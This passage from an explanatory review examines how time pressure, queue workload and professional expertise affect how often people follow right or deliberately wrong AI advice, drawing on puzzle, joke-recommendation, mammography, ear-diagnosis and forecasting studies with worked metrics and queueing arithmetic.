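The time limit made people less accurate but did not make them follow more wrong advice. They also opened the chatbot slightly less often (49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%). A hard cut-off affects the use of a chatbot differently from the use of a recommendation already on the screen, which can explain why these results seem to conflict with Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment. People had 30 seconds to read the puzzle, type a question, read the reply and enter an answer, so consulting the chatbot did not save them time.

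Unanswered puzzles may also have hidden a rise in overreliance. People who opened the chatbot and then ran out of time did not adopt its answer, whatever they thought of it. If such cases explain the whole fall in following right advice, from 80.3% to 67.4%, about 16% of consultations under the time limit ended without an answer. When the advice was wrong, people who did finish would then have followed it about 86% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a limit. The true figure may be lower, since hurried people could also have rejected some right advice.

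Across all participants in Shaw and Nave's pooled data, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, both when people had no chatbot and when they had an accurate one. Hurried people still did much better with an accurate chatbot than with none. Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate chatbot protects people from the effects of time pressure, based on frequent users, whose accuracy with right advice fell by about 9 points under the limit, compared with 17.5 points among people who used the chatbot once or never. But participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

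### Bonuses combined with feedback

The bonus and feedback in Study 3 had a clearer effect. With them, people rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without them, and followed correct advice slightly more often. They became better at telling the two apart but still followed most of the wrong advice.

The same people received both money and feedback, so the design cannot show which caused the improvement. Money gives people a reason to check, while people can learn from feedback that the puzzles contain traps and that the chatbot makes mistakes, which someone who trusts it might otherwise never discover. Accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot rose by 22 points, so people became better at the puzzles themselves as well as more careful with advice.

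Money alone reduced mistakes in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, but Study 3 combined a bonus with feedback, so it does not measure the effect of stakes alone. To separate the two effects, researchers would need two more groups, one with only the bonus and one with only the feedback.

### Less checking and lower unaided accuracy

A deadline can increase overreliance by leading people to check less. It can also make people worse at the task, so the AI's advice becomes better relative to their own judgment. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, the AI scored 70% with or without the timer, while people working alone scored 66% without it and 51% with it. The AI's lead grew from 4 points to 19. In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, the chatbot was right about half the time, while the accuracy of people working without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6% under time pressure. The chatbot's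 lead grew from about 3 points to 17.

Following more advice can be a sensible response to this change, even if it means accepting more errors. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that cognitive surrender does not mean using AI is irrational, because AI improves judgment in many settings. But the alien doctors received no feedback during their shifts, and nobody in Study 2 knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time. People who relied on the AI more may have sensed that they were struggling without knowing whether the AI was any better.

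Time pressure also reduces what people can do alone on longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read seven documents about a polluted water supply, then write an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's settlement offer. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, with a hard cut-off. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents.

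| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 30 minutes | Essay score, 10 minutes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.76 | 2.75 | 3.01 |
| First third | 4.51 | 3.80 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 4.71 | 3.49 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 5.77 | 1.86 | 3.91 |

The short deadline roughly halved the scores of people without a chatbot but had much less effect on those who had one from the start. This interaction between deadline and chatbot access was statistically significant (p < 0.001), although the scores of these two groups did not differ significantly at either deadline. People who had to wait for the chatbot did worst with 10 minutes. Many of them couldn't use it effectively in the time left, much like people who had to consult a chatbot within 30 seconds.

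The essay experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it cannot measure overreliance. But it shows why AI help can be more valuable under a deadline, even when the AI is no better.

### What happened when people rejected the chatbot

Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all three studies seems to show that time pressure increases cognitive surrender. The odds of following wrong advice, compared with rejecting it and answering correctly, were 3.19 times as high under the time limit (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). But this comparison leaves out people who rejected the advice and then gave a wrong answer of their own. The shares for all three outcomes, with the figures for no time limit worked out from the reported changes, tell a different story:

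| When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong | No time limit (approximate) | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

People followed wrong advice only slightly more often under the 30-second limit, but those who rejected it were much less likely to find the right answer. About three-quarters of them found it without a limit, compared with fewer than a third under the limit, though some of the others may have run out of time. Most of the apparent increase in surrender therefore reflects people's reduced ability to solve the puzzles rather than a greater willingness to accept the chatbot's answers.

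### Measures that tell the two effects apart

All three sets of experiments included a group without AI at each time limit, which shows how much the deadline lowers people's accuracy when they work alone. This makes the experiments more informative than studies that time only people with advice, but the comparison doesn't show whether people checked the advice.

Response times are weak evidence of whether people checked the AI's advice. With the timer on, people with advice-first help took an average of 41 seconds per alien, nearly as long as the 44 seconds taken by people without AI. Copying the recommendation would take only a few seconds, so they can't all have done that. But some people could have copied while others solved the whole puzzle, and some may have spent the time confused rather than checking.

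Comparing how often people follow wrong and inferior recommendations helps show how they use the AI. Someone who checks a recommended medicine against the rules will reject a wrong one but may accept an inferior one, because it does treat the patient. Someone who copies the AI will accept both, and someone who ignores it will usually accept neither. In 2025, Swaroop and colleagues used this pattern to infer that many participants verified the AI's answer and then stopped looking for a better one. Again among the half who overrelied less, participants given a random mix of help throughout followed 55% of inferior recommendations but only 18% of wrong ones. The 2024 results combine wrong and inferior recommendations, so the 18-point rise could mean that hurried people stopped checking, or that they still checked but no longer searched for the best medicine.

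Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. People without a chatbot produced about two more such arguments when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, while people who had one throughout produced only 0.07 more. The extra time led the second group to do little more thinking of their own, so removing a deadline may not restore checking, at least when the advice is available from the start.

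A decide-first procedure can show whether a deadline reduces people's ability to answer correctly or makes them more willing to defer to the AI. Suppose that an AI is wrong in 100 cases. Without a deadline, people first answer 70 of them correctly and keep 56 of those answers after seeing the advice. With a deadline, they first answer only 50 correctly and keep 40. If everyone who was wrong at first stays wrong, the share of wrong final answers rises from 44% to 60%. RSR is 0.8 in both conditions (56 ÷ 70 and 40 ÷ 50), so the deadline has made people less accurate but no more likely to abandon a right answer. A lower RSR with the deadline would have meant that the advice had more influence on people who first answered correctly.

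Even this measure depends on which stage is timed. A limit on the first answer mainly reduces what people can work out alone, whereas a limit on the revision leaves them less time to consider the advice. Swaroop and colleagues' decide-first group had a recommended time for both stages at once, so we cannot tell from its results which stage's timing mattered.

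## Workload and when in the decision time runs short

A doctor may be short of time while she studies a scan, or later, while she reconsiders her reading after seeing the software's label. Swaroop and colleagues put people under time pressure in both stages at once, so separating the two effects requires other experiments.

### Time to look and time to reconsider

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had to look at a problem and the time they had to make a final decision. Participants solved spatial reasoning problems and estimated counts, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. They followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of looking time depended on the task. People generally stuck to their first answers, though they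 acted more independently when a task engaged their reasoning.

Extra time made people follow the AI more, although hurry is supposed to make people defer. One possible explanation is that people under time pressure tend to choose whichever answer needs no further work. If they decide before seeing the advice, that is their own answer, because changing it means understanding the advice, comparing it with their first answer and admitting a mistake. If they see the advice first, it is the AI's recommendation, which is already on the screen. A deadline could then cause underreliance when people decide first and overreliance when they see the advice first.

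Following the AI more often is an improvement only if people mainly adopt its correct suggestions, so that RAIR rises by more than RSR falls.

In a pathology experiment, by contrast, people relied slightly more on AI advice under a time limit. Participants in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, and the time limit applied to the assessments they made with AI help. Reliance, on a scale from 0 (no agreement with the advice) to 1 (complete agreement), averaged 0.49 without the limit and 0.55 with it. Confidence hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5). The difference in reliance is small and based on 280 assessments in each condition. It is also nearly identical to the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 in *Stuck on Suggestions*, so the two papers may describe the same experiment and should not count as two confirmations. The type of answer may matter,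 because someone in a hurry can move a percentage a little towards the AI's figure but can't partly follow its advice when choosing between two options.

### Whether more time weakens anchoring

In two experiments from 2020, the AI's prediction was on the screen from the start. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts such as past failures, absences and weekly study hours. The AI was a simple statistical model. Participants practised on 15 cases and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 new cases in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in random order.

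To include errors that participants could catch, the researchers reversed the AI's prediction in eight medium-difficulty cases that it had got right. Participants agreed with these false predictions 52% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 33% of the time when they had 25. The fitted line for this overreliance falls by about 1 percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), so the effect could be very small.

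On the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of these cases, judging from the published accuracy figures. More time helped people reject wrong advice only when they knew enough to spot the error, as the cost-benefit account would predict.

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time weakens anchoring. But the experiment had no group working without the AI at each time limit, so participants may simply have judged students better when they had more time. Participants also could not gain anything by hurrying, because the next case did not appear until the time was up. Outside a laboratory, people who take the full 25 seconds usually have less time for something else.

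### A rule for giving uncertain cases more time

A team that checks invoices for fraud may have thousands to review and only so many hours. Rastogi and colleagues propose that it should spend the most time on the cases where the AI is least confident. Their rule sets a long time t_L for low-confidence cases and a short time t_H for high-confidence ones, so that

p × t_L + (1 − p) × t_H = T ÷ N

where p is the share of low-confidence cases, T is the total time and N is the number of cases. With half the cases in each class, 25 and 10 seconds average 17.5.

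They prove that the best plan is to make t_H, the time spent on each high-confidence case, as short as allowed, provided that extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. Under those assumptions, moving a second from a high-confidence case to a low-confidence one can't lower accuracy. The second assumption is strong, because it means a longer look never helps when the AI is confident.

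The researchers tested the rule with 479 new participants and 40 student cases. This time the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so participants had useful information that it lacked. The AI and people working alone were each right about 60% of the time.

| Group | Time per case | Right on all cases | Right when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 s | 61.5% | 36.4% |
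| AI, random time | 10 or 25 s | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time set by the rule | 10 or 25 s | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time set by the rule, confidence shown | 10 or 25 s | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The people without AI and those following the rule had 25 seconds on the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong. The people who saw the AI's prediction did 24 percentage points worse. Lack of time can't explain that difference, so the wrong prediction must have led people away from answers they could have reached alone.

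The rule by itself barely helped. Raising the time on these cases from 17.5 to 25 seconds improved accuracy by about 1 point, compared with the 7 or 8 points expected from the average effect in the first experiment. The difference may have arisen because the reversed predictions in that experiment were unusually easy to catch.

Accuracy rose further, to 43.8%, when participants also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high", which explained why they had more or less time. No group saw the confidence label with equal time for every case, so the label might have worked just as well if the time had not varied.

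On the high-confidence cases, people who had only 10 seconds and followed the rule without the label agreed with the AI 84% of the time, compared with about 88% for people given equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues had expected the shorter time to make people usually agree. They suspect that participants came to distrust the AI because they always spent the longest on its least reliable predictions. The AI was also overconfident. It gave each high-confidence prediction a probability of at least 75%, but only 70% were right, and a rule that takes time away from confident predictions depends on that confidence being justified.

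### Recommending jokes to a queue of customers

In many jobs, nobody sets a time limit for each case, and the pressure comes from the people waiting. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) studied this kind of workload by having participants recommend jokes to simulated customers. University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants. For each customer, the participant saw ratings of four jokes and recommended one of eight others. Some participants could use an algorithm, either superior or inferior, that predicted the customer's favourite from the same four ratings. The researchers also varied how fast customers arrived.

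According to the instructions Snyder and colleagues gave the group with a heavy load and the superior algorithm, participants played five rounds of five minutes. Customers arrived at random, one every 8 seconds on average, and formed a visible line at the side of the screen. Participants earned money for each joke according to the customer's rating, plus a bonus for speed, which was timed from the customer's arrival and so included the wait in line. They earned nothing for customers still waiting when a round ended.

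Participants chose whether to follow the algorithm's advice and how quickly to do so. Both a heavier load and a better algorithm made them more willing to use the advice. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the superior algorithm recommended better jokes and those with the inferior one recommended slightly worse jokes. Some people with the inferior algorithm must therefore have followed advice worse than their own choice would have been, although the experiment did not score individual recommendations for overreliance.

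Participants in every condition would have earned more by working faster, but customers got through the system faster with an algorithm than without one only when the load was heavy and the algorithm was superior. In that condition, participants also handled customers more quickly when they used the algorithm, especially in later rounds, when they increasingly accepted its suggestion by default.

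Time pressure may not be the only reason that a heavy load increased reliance. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), reported that participants relied very little on the algorithm overall, although telling them about its benefits in general terms increased their reliance. It also reported that the effect of load grew over time. Snyder and colleagues attributed this growth to participants under heavy load serving more customers, which gave them more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. To separate the effects of practice and time pressure, researchers could compare people who have served the same number of customers rather than worked for the same number of minutes.

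### Why following advice need not save time

In the joke experiment, people could follow advice quickly because a single click both revealed the algorithm's suggestion and selected it. People can still be slow if they work out their own answer before comparing it with the suggestion. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a range of behaviour from careful consultation to automatic acceptance.

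As a made-up example, suppose a participant needs 10 seconds to choose a joke, another 3 to compare her choice with the algorithm's, and only 2 to accept a suggestion without thinking.

| What she does | Time per customer |
|---|---|
| Chooses alone | 10 s |
| Chooses, then compares | 13 s |
| Accepts without thinking | 2 s |

If she always compares, the algorithm slows her down by 3 seconds per customer, even if she follows every suggestion. If she accepts a share q of suggestions without thinking and compares the rest, she averages 13 − 11q seconds per customer. That is faster than the 10 seconds she takes without the algorithm only if q is more than about 27%. Two people could submit the same recommendations at very different speeds, and a measure such as the agreement fraction would be the same for both.

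Snyder told the University of Michigan that workers take an algorithm's advice quickly only if they trust it and the workload is right. Checking every suggestion is a sensible way to start with an unknown algorithm, but it delays any gain in speed until the worker has learned how good the algorithm is.

AI suggestions can save time from the start if they replace slow work. According to the special issue's introduction, Zhang and Narayandas (2025) found in a field experiment that customer service agents at a meal delivery platform responded faster with AI-generated suggestions, and that the least experienced agents benefited most. Accepting a suggested joke saves a participant only thinking, but accepting a suggested reply probably also saves an agent a good deal of typing.

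### How one slow decision delays later customers

When other people are waiting, a slow decision delays them too. Suppose customers arrive exactly every 8 seconds and each normally takes 6. If the first takes 20 seconds instead, she finishes 14 seconds late. The 2 spare seconds between customers shorten the delay a little each time, so the next six finish 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds late before the line clears. The delays add up to 56 seconds, three-quarters of which fall on people behind the first customer. If customers arrived every 24 seconds, the same slow decision would delay nobody else.

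Random arrivals make this worse, because customers sometimes come in bunches. If each customer takes the same time s and one arrives every A seconds on average, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before service as

wait = ρ × s ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ)), where ρ = s ÷ A

Here ρ is the share of time the worker is busy. The formula describes a long-running queue, so waits in a five-minute round that starts with an empty queue would be shorter.

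| Time spent on each customer | Average wait, one arrival every 8 s | Average wait, one arrival every 24 s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 2 s | 0.4 s |
| 6 s | 9 s | 1 s |
| 7 s | 24.5 s | 1.4 s |

Going from 6 to 7 seconds per customer adds more than 15 seconds to the average wait under the heavy load, but less than half a second under the light load. A worker who averages 8 seconds or more under the heavy load never catches up in the long run. This may help explain why Snyder and colleagues found faster service only under a heavy load, since a small saving per customer shortens the line a lot when the worker is nearly always busy, but hardly at all when she often has nobody to serve.

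In the cost-benefit model, a queue makes checking advice less worthwhile because each check also delays everyone waiting. A busy worker might therefore reasonably accept advice that she would have checked when the queue was shorter, even though the case, the AI and the stakes are the same.

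## Decisions that need professional knowledge

Checking AI advice takes knowledge as well as time. In the cost-benefit model, people who can't recognise an AI's mistakes gain nothing by checking, so laypeople, students and junior doctors would follow wrong advice more often than specialists.

Most studies of this prediction give the same task to people with different amounts of experience, so they measure the effect of the participants' own expertise rather than the effect of how much expertise a decision requires.

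### Radiologists and wrong mammogram ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram from what appeared to be an AI system but was a simulation. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

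| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's advice was correct, so a hospital whose AI was usually right might not notice how little a beginner could do without it. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, did much better than the other two groups. They disagreed with correct advice no more often than beginners did, so their advantage did not come from distrusting the system in general.

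The 60-point gap in accuracy among inexperienced radiologists reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the help from right advice. Nobody rated the mammograms without advice, so the size of each effect is unknown. If these radiologists would have rated half of the mammograms correctly without advice, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 30 points. The mammograms with wrong advice may also have been harder to rate.

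*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the false alarm. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage rests on 30 readings, probably by three people, so the result for the most experienced group could easily be particular to those three readers.

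### Ear infections, from students to senior doctors

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested a larger group of 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden between September 2023 and June 2024. Participants saw 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and chose between a normal ear, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities to favour the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for 3.

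| Clinical experience | Correct when the AI was right: alone → with advice | Correct when the AI was wrong: alone → with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students (73) | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years (78) | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years (74) | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more (34) | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Every group did better with right advice and worse with wrong advice. On the three photographs with wrong advice, participants' accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, but their average confidence was 3.2 out of 6 both times.

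Hedman and colleagues summarised the changes with two ratios:

automation bias = right answers given up ÷ right answers kept, when only the AI was wrong

detrimental algorithmic aversion = wrong answers kept ÷ wrong answers corrected, when only the AI was right

Across all participants, the first ratio was 174 ÷ 148, or about 1.2, so people gave up slightly more right answers than they kept. The second was 746 ÷ 784, or about 0.95. The ratios use the same cases as RSR and RAIR, but they compare the two outcomes with each other instead of with their total. Adding 1 to a ratio and dividing 1 by the result gives the corresponding RSR or RAIR, so a bias ratio of 1.4 gives an RSR of 1 ÷ 2.4, or 0.42.

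| Clinical experience | Automation bias | RSR | Algorithmic aversion | RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 0.42 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

RSR and RAIR both rise with experience. Senior doctors kept more of their right answers (RSR) and corrected more of their wrong ones (RAIR), so they were better at telling which advice to follow, and not simply more or less willing to follow it.

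Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of the most experienced doctors in Hedman and colleagues' study by 20 percentage points, the largest fall of any group, though students lost a bigger share of their right answers. Hedman and colleagues still conclude that wrong advice did not mislead these doctors, because their bias ratio was below 1. Their ratio of 0.9 means that they gave up nine right answers for every ten they kept. A ratio of 1 is a poor threshold for safety because people who reach it have given up half of their right answers.

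The results have other weaknesses. Three photographs is a very small sample, and these were harder than the rest, since participants working alone diagnosed them correctly 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. The published figures are also inconsistent. The counts behind the ratios imply that participants were right 70% of the time with advice, but the paper reports 75%, a difference of about 240 answers. If all of these were corrections missing from the counts, the overall RAIR would be about 0.67 instead of 0.51.

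This experiment also comes close to testing the effect of required expertise, because the same people faced diagnoses of different difficulty and the AI made one error on each. With advice, they recognised 86% of acute infections, up from 77% alone, and 66% of ears with fluid, up from 46%. The gain was much larger for the harder diagnosis, where there was more room for improvement, but advice removed a little under 40% of the errors in both cases. The results therefore give no sign that people were more willing to follow the AI when the diagnosis was harder.

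### Doctors given wrong answers by a language model

A written case with a history, symptoms and test results gives a doctor more ways to notice that a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit than a photograph of an eardrum does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through such written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output.

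The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. They could use their normal resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, and the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which version each participant had received graded the answers.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
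|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the difference between the groups on the altered cases, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, their reasoning scores differed by about 28 points on the altered ones. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may therefore have been even larger.

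As with the mammograms, there was no unaided group. Doctors in the second group saw three wrong recommendations in place of three correct ones, so the trial cannot separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of losing correct advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that every participant had been trained. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but they might have done worse without it.

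*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made their decisions significantly less accurate than unaided decisions. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, though this figure must refer to odds unless the professionals were right less than 10% of the time without help.

Doctors may be reacting to advice in general more than to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally under both labels.

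### Experts who discount advice

Other research suggests that the main danger with experts is underreliance. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 online workers. Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. Participants then saw advice, labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people, and could revise their answers.

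The researchers measured reliance by "weight on advice":

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight people give to advice is the share of the distance they move from their first guess toward it. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 149 has moved 6 of the 20 pounds, a weight of 0.3. In earlier research, people typically moved 30–35% of the way. The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals moved less than 30% of the way and heavily discounted advice from both sources, so they were not reacting against algorithms in particular.

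The online workers' forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice came from an algorithm, but about as accurate when it came from people. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate.

The advice itself was mixed, however. Forecast errors were measured by the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
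|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries | 20% | no | 0.08 |
| Cyber sanctions | 12% | yes | 1.55 |
| UK begins to leave the EU | 54% | yes | 0.42 |

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.50. The advice averaged 0.68, which is worse, because its sanctions forecast was so wrong. Professionals who discounted that forecast showed good judgment, whatever they thought of algorithms.

Calling the professionals "experts" also overstates how specialised they were. They rated how often their job required forecasts at an average of 3.7, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day). National security experience doesn't help anyone guess a man's weight or Tesla's sales, yet the main analysis pooled all four tasks. The professionals were older than the online workers and almost all were men, so something other than knowledge may explain their reluctance.

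This result seems to contradict the ear study, in which the most experienced doctors were the most willing to accept correct advice. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A doctor who sees an unexpected diagnosis can look at the eardrum again and may notice what she missed, but a forecaster who sees "54%" has nothing further to examine and can only decide how much to trust her own opinion. Expertise could then make people more likely to accept correct advice when they can check it, and less likely to accept any advice when they can't.

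People who are more confident but no more skilled can also rely too little on AI advice. In the ear study, men and women were about equally accurate alone, but men were more confident (4.1 against 3.8 out of 6). When the AI was right, men corrected about 45% of their wrong answers and women corrected about 55% (aversion ratios of 1.2 and 0.82). Wrong advice misled men and women equally often.

Doctors sometimes gain surprisingly little from a capable model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4, a model since replaced, and others only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first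 impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. Medical Economics reports that aversion to algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors, but the radiologists and the senior doctors in the ear study do not fit that pattern.

To compare novices with experts, De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025), in *Can Less Be More?*, asked 10 medical students and 11 doctors to diagnose and treat forearm fractures in children. One system recommended a single answer and justified it, while the other gave feedback on answers the participant proposed. Medical experts scripted both systems, with errors in 3 of the 12 cases.

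De Vries and colleagues suggest that only novices over-relied on the second system. When the system was wrong, students did somewhat better with the single recommendation, and doctors did slightly better with feedback on their own ideas. But the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.21). The estimated effect was medium (d = 0.57, rough 95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.4), and a study with 21 people could reliably detect only a very large one. The paper's text is also inconsistent with the note under its results table about which system a positive number favours. The experiment therefore does not settle whether novices and experts need different kinds of support.

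### Laypeople using medical chatbots

Patients now consult language models without a doctor present. In Ahn and Alikhani's survey, people who read medical scenarios felt less able than most other respondents to make sense of the information. But a chatbot's explanations are in ordinary words, which may make its advice seem easier to judge than it is.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised experiment in which members of the public read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They had help from either a language model or any source they would normally use. The models alone identified the conditions far more often than people using the same models did. People with a model did no better than people with their usual sources.

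This gap is wider than the one among doctors, and overreliance alone can't explain it. If people had copied a model's answers to complete descriptions of the cases, they would have done about as well as the model. But a layperson has to decide which symptoms to mention, and may leave out the one that matters. The model may then give a reasonable answer to an incomplete question, or list several conditions for the user to choose from. Even when its answer is right, the user may not believe it. Researchers can't distinguish poor questions from underreliance using only a final score, so they would also need to record each person's questions, the model's replies and which parts of those replies the person used.

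Tests of models on written cases skip most of these steps because the case already contains the relevant facts. Trials with doctors have a similar weakness. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most of the randomised evidence comes from static text or structured tasks, not from consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information.

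Patients say they have little confidence in chatbots, but many use them. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* reports a survey at one ear, nose and throat clinic. Median confidence in recommendations was 5 for doctors, 5 for doctors who used a language model, and 2 for language models alone, so patients did not seem to mind the technology if a doctor took part. Yet 32% had used a model to learn about the condition that brought them to the clinic. The survey did not record what they did with the answers, so it does not show whether they acted on a model's advice.

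People who say in a questionnaire that they distrust AI may still follow it when it gives them a recommendation. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 online participants guessed a weight from a photograph. On average, they moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30% when it was labelled as coming from other people, although the advice was identical. Guessing a weight carries no medical risk, so the preference may not extend to advice about a person's own illness.

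### Why experience protects people only partly

The cost-benefit model gives one reason why even specialists follow wrong advice. Checking can correct an AI error (with probability *d*) or overturn right advice (with probability *f*). It improves accuracy only if *d* ÷ *f* exceeds a threshold that rises with the AI's accuracy. In the mammogram and ear studies, a rough value for *d* is the share of correct answers when the advice was wrong, and a rough value for *f* is the share of incorrect answers when the advice was right.

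| Group | *d* | *f* | *d* ÷ *f* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms (AI right on 28 of 40)** | | | | |
| Inexperienced | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Very experienced | 0.46 | 0.18 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| **Eardrums (AI right on 18 of 21)** | | | | |
| Medical students | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Up to 5 years | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
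| 6–10 years | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| 11 years or more | 0.36 | 0.13 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

In both studies, beginners were as likely to be wrong when the AI was right as to be right when the AI was wrong. For experienced people, the second was well over twice as likely as the first, mainly because they caught more of the AI's errors. But only the very experienced radiologists did better than someone who accepted every recommendation, and only slightly. The senior doctors in the ear study were about as good at telling right advice from wrong, but they scored 80% and would have scored 86% by copying the AI.

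An experienced doctor working with an accurate AI therefore has good reason to follow most of its advice, though she will then accept some of its mistakes. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so her experience still matters when an error is dangerous.

Experience also helps least on the cases that are hardest for everyone. An expert can reject an absurd recommendation at once, but a plausible one may sway her when she is already unsure about a borderline case. Even the most experienced doctors were right only 56% of the time on the three difficult eardrums before they saw any advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in which senior radiologists still made a biased decision in about one in six manipulated cases, despite heatmaps meant to show which parts of the image had influenced the AI.

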